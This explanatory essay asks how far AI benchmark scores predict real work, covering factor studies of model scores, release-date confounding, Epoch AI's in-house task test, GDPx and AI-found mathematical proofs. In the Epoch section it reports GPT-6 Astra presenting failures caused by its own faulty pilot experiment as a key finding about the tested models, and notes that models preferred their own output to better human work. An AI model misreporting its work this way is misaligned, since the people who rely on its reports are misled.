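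### What it means for tests to share a factor

Factor analysis, the method behind some ability profiles, starts from the correlations between test scores, such as many models' scores in mathematics, programming and history. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise exactly in step, and 0 means neither helps predict the other.

| Pair of tests | Correlation | One-factor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.8 |
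| Mathematics and history | 0.63 | 0.9 × 0.7 |
| Programming and history | 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 |

A single hidden quantity, or factor, could produce all three correlations. It would need to correlate at 0.9 with the mathematics score, 0.8 with programming and 0.7 with history. Statisticians call these numbers loadings, and the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for mathematics and 49% for history.

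A chart-reading test with a loading of 0.6 should have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, with the history test. If the correlation is actually 0.70, the two tests share something that the first factor leaves out, and the analyst would add a second factor.

The calculation doesn't identify the hidden quantity, which could be general ability, but could also be the model's size or release year.

### What studies of many models found

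*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reviews several factor studies of language models and adds a new one. Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Burnell et al. (2023) and Maimon et al. (2026) used fewer models and more tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell's 2023 study | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
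| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor |

The studies find between one and eight factors, partly because researchers use different rules for deciding when a factor is large enough to count. All the results are consistent with one strong common factor, so the studies disagree mainly about how much structure remains beyond that factor.

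Zhu used a snapshot of the testing company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The 96 "models" are configurations, so a model listed at several levels of reasoning can appear more than once. Four of the 12 benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

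Before the analysis, Zhu decided to count a factor only if it was larger than expected from random data of the same size. Only one factor met this threshold, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

Zhu got a different result from a second test, which hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A model's plain average on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, while three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement suggests that a single number misses something, but it is small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. The 77% may overstate how well academic tests alone predict economic ones, because the eleven included the other three economic benchmarks.

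Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same ability. They ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or too sensitive to formatting. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. Summarisation was the only capability label whose benchmarks formed a distinct group.

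The result was the same for individual questions. Desai and colleagues predicted each model's answers using either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores improved the predictions no more for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests.

Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between scores about twice as strongly as a shared label did. Tests in which another language model grades free-form answers mostly formed a separate group. Some apparent ability may therefore be skill at producing answers that a certain kind of grader scores highly.

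The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias. A typical question is which of Maria and John is strong, given only that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

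The method can also produce negative correlations. Models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of whether they answer harmless ones, so those tests measure different things. But Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of models' general strength before comparing the labels. Reasoning and knowledge could still be distinct abilities whose differences are hard to see among models that range from very weak to very strong.

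### How far this answers Goertzel

In the discussion under Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Tim Tyler called intelligence testing a solved problem. Goertzel replied that psychologists had solved it only for certain forms of human intelligence, since a machine's abilities need not be correlated the way a person's are.

A language model that does well on one test usually does well on others, including tests of quite different subjects. These correlations are a good partial answer to whether high scores carry over. Goertzel had no comparable population of machines to study in 2011.

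But these samples consist almost entirely of general-purpose language models and don't include systems like NVARC, the puzzle solver that can no longer write English. Adding a few hundred such specialists, each built for a different test, would sharply reduce the correlations. Goertzel is therefore still right about machines in general. A score indicates a system's other abilities only if the system resembles the ones in which researchers found the correlation, so a tester needs to know something about how developers built the system.

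### Why age, size or training could produce the factor

Language models' scores on different tasks could correlate simply because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age, and the correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age.

Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, the factor explained 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks had in common, down from 74.5%. The drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. Zhu also describes a study by Ryan Kearns in which adjusting for model size instead lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

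Release date can account for much of the correlation between two tests. Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.7 with release date and the two have a correlation of 0.79 with each other. Date alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, between them. Among models released at the same time, the correlation would be (0.79 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 0.59. That is still substantial, but a much weaker basis for predicting one score from the other.

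These adjustments remove some real progress along with the trend. Later models are more capable partly because they have better data and training methods, and Zhu doesn't treat the effect of date as mere noise. Developers also draw on similar text and train for similar kinds of tests, which could raise many scores together even if no single ability underlies them. Leaderboard data can't separate these causes, because a leaderboard's operator doesn't control how developers train their models.

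The general factor is therefore more useful for comparing models from different years than for choosing between two current ones. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* divides Epoch AI's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch later re-estimated Astra's overall score at 169. Gaps of two or three points are within the index's margin of error, but they suggest that models with similar totals can have different strengths.

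### Why two sound results may not combine

An argument from a benchmark score to real-world use usually involves several steps. For example, a high score has to mean that the model writes good drafts, and a human reviewer then has to catch the remaining mistakes. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows that evidence for each step doesn't guarantee the conclusion.

In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches a legal database. Both results could be true even if a fifth of the finished memos were wrong because the product failed to find a controlling case. The lawyers check only the citations in the draft, and neither study measured how often cases were missing.

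Reynolds cites Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Vendors had advertised such tools as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases, but both companies' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds's other example is harder to spot because both studies cover the same systems and requests. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of all defective drafts (a figure added here for illustration).

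| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts per 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 4 | 50 |
| Defects in the finished work | 6 | 0 |
| Prediction from the 90% average | 1 | 5 |

The high-scoring system writes better drafts, but the finished work is worse because its mistakes are subtler and reviewers miss more of them. To predict the quality of finished work, an analyst needs to know how often reviewers catch each system's mistakes, not just the average across all systems.

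Problems within a benchmark can also compound. Caban proposes estimating a benchmark's validity by multiplying the validity of its tasks, simulated users and grading, so 70%, 80% and 75% would give 42%. This is only a rule of thumb, since nobody can measure "percent valid" precisely and errors can overlap or cancel out. But the individual problems are real. In a study of τ-Bench, where agents serve customers, success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Two later versions of τ-Bench are among Zhu's four economic benchmarks.

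An organisation can avoid much of this chain by testing a model on a sample of its own work. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local test takes the benchmark's place as evidence rather than confirming what the benchmark was supposed to show. The result is good evidence about that workplace but much weaker evidence about others.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested AI models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Graders use the same list of requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% across five categories of work.

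The two models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had been given many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Astra ran a pilot experiment that allowed the tested models too little text, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark question about experimental design might not have revealed this mistake, because avoiding it required Astra to notice a problem in its own experiment.

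Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, but when Hong tested these and four other models in November, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

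GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, although it scored about five points higher on the index. Unless Epoch changed its tasks or grading between the rounds, that gain brought no visible improvement on this work. Fable's score rose 17 points over the same period. The index correctly placed both models near the top, but it didn't predict which would be more useful to Epoch.

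The finding that no model passed any task understates what models can do. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and that step is now partly automated. If testers remove tasks once models can do them, only the tasks they fail will remain. A fairer measure of progress would keep the old tasks and count how many of them models can now take over.

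An average of 65% also doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements. A model also usually has to meet all of a task's requirements. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would complete about 1% of such tasks perfectly. At 82%, it would complete about 14%. Real requirements aren't independent, but a model can still improve a great deal before an employer can stop checking its work.

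### Benchmarks built from paid work

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable tasks. On the leaderboard Zhu studied, GDPval scores are Elo ratings, which rank models relative to one another. A model with a higher rating tends to do better than one with a lower rating, but a client might not accept either model's work. Zhu could also predict GDPval scores fairly well from the other benchmarks. Zhu cites a study of only ten models by Wan and colleagues, in which tests built around particular occupations predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did in most comparisons.

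In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that anyone tracking the most advanced models should focus on the fields where those models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out industries such as government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it makes the results a poor guide to how much of the whole economy AI could automate.

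Two tests of realistic work, published within about ten days of each other, ranked the same two models in opposite orders. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx but was 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Both results could be right, because designing chips and planning a research project are different jobs. Kan and colleagues also found Astra weak at software engineering, where Lee had found Astra's predecessor trailing. Because the two tests are unrelated, their agreement is better evidence of a lasting weakness than either result alone.

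Scores on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects have risen along with scores on ordinary benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 1.7%, and Claude Fable 5, which is about 12 points higher on Epoch's index, scored 15.8%. This is evidence that progress on benchmarks carries over to paid work, though from a very low starting point. According to figures a reader quoted under Hong and colleagues' post, 45.6% of failures in the early results were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

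If the trend in this comparison continues, Fable 5.2 would complete about two thirds of the projects, which someone could check. The odds of completing a project rose about elevenfold between GPT-5 and Fable 5, and this forecast assumes they rise elevenfold again with Fable 5.2, which is about another 12 points ahead on the index. Two data points are weak support for a forecast, and Epoch's own test is a reason to expect a lower figure. But a result near two thirds would show that the index predicts freelance work well, while a result near 20% would show that it no longer does.

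Companies often base claims about office work directly on this kind of score. OpenAI says Astra can fill out forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, and reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra took about 40 minutes a task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. Astra is much faster, but a customer also needs to know how long it takes to find and fix the work that failed.

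### How much research OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI has measured how its agents perform on tasks closer to its own daily work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The agents' average success rate covers very different kinds of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, and that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

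Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of more than five hours on METR's self-contained tasks. Almost a year later, OpenAI's agents were completing slightly less than half of tasks that take people two to four hours. Part of the gap may come from how each organisation counts time. METR times people who are new to a project, so if OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, a task it counts as three hours could take an outsider much longer. The rest may arise because real projects are messier, and METR also found that models succeed less often on messier tasks.

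The rise from 23% to 46% could understate or overstate progress, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. Researchers who trust the agents more than they did in March may give them harder work, which would hold the success rate down. They may also have learned which tasks the agents do well, which could raise the rate without any change in the models. OpenAI could separate these effects by running October's agents on a sample of March's tasks.

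### Results that no benchmark contained

The strongest evidence that high scores reflect real ability comes from work on previously unsolved problems. By the end of the summer, OpenAI had announced results on open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity. Much more famous problems were solved in the autumn.

In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside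 force.

In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT needs exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's machine-checked proof and the simpler ones that researchers posted within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, followed in November.

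Contamination can't explain these results, because the answers weren't in anyone's training data. The dispute over Navier–Stokes concerns where one method came from and doesn't affect the other problems. Developers also couldn't have tuned their models on thousands of near-copies of the Riemann hypothesis. In Chollet's terms, the systems had to work out a great deal that their training didn't supply. Anyone who believed that language models can only recombine known solutions would have thought these results almost impossible.

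These results are weaker evidence of breadth because they all come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a problem has an exact statement and a computer can check a finished proof. Suppose 10,000 agents worked separately and each had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof. About ten would succeed, and the checker would identify them. On a task with no checker, someone would have to find the ten good answers among 9,990 bad ones. The real agents may not have worked like this, but the example shows how reliable checking can make success likely overall even when each attempt will probably fail.

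Epoch's tasks provided no such help. Astra received no sign that its experiment was faulty, and models that prefer their own output to better work can't check their own work. Ease of checking is only part of the explanation, however. OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 25% of tasks involving code for serving models, even though engineers can test whether such code runs and how fast.

Companies also have little reason to announce the problems their systems failed to solve. A system that failed a hundred times for each success would seem much less dependable than one that failed once or twice, though its successes would still be genuine.

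The comparison is also difficult because some of the proofs came from internal systems, and the public models in Epoch's test may be less capable. Fable 5.2 helps because it appears on both sides of the comparison. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it solved two open problems in theoretical physics. It is also one of the models that failed to meet Epoch's standard on any task. A physicist who could solve those problems would probably learn to do most of Epoch's work fairly quickly, but it isn't safe to infer the same about a machine. Goertzel made this point about verbal analogies.

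Still, Fable 5.2 is far broader than Deep Blue was, since it met about four fifths of Epoch's requirements. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this standard but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem.

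Epoch could test how much of the gap between proving theorems and doing office work comes from the difficulty of checking the work. It could let a model make 100 attempts at each office task and have an experienced employee choose the best one. If the chosen attempts usually met the employee standard, the model would already have most of the ability it needs and would mainly lack a way to recognise good work. If even the best of 100 attempts fell short, success in mathematics would be a poor guide to what the model could do elsewhere.
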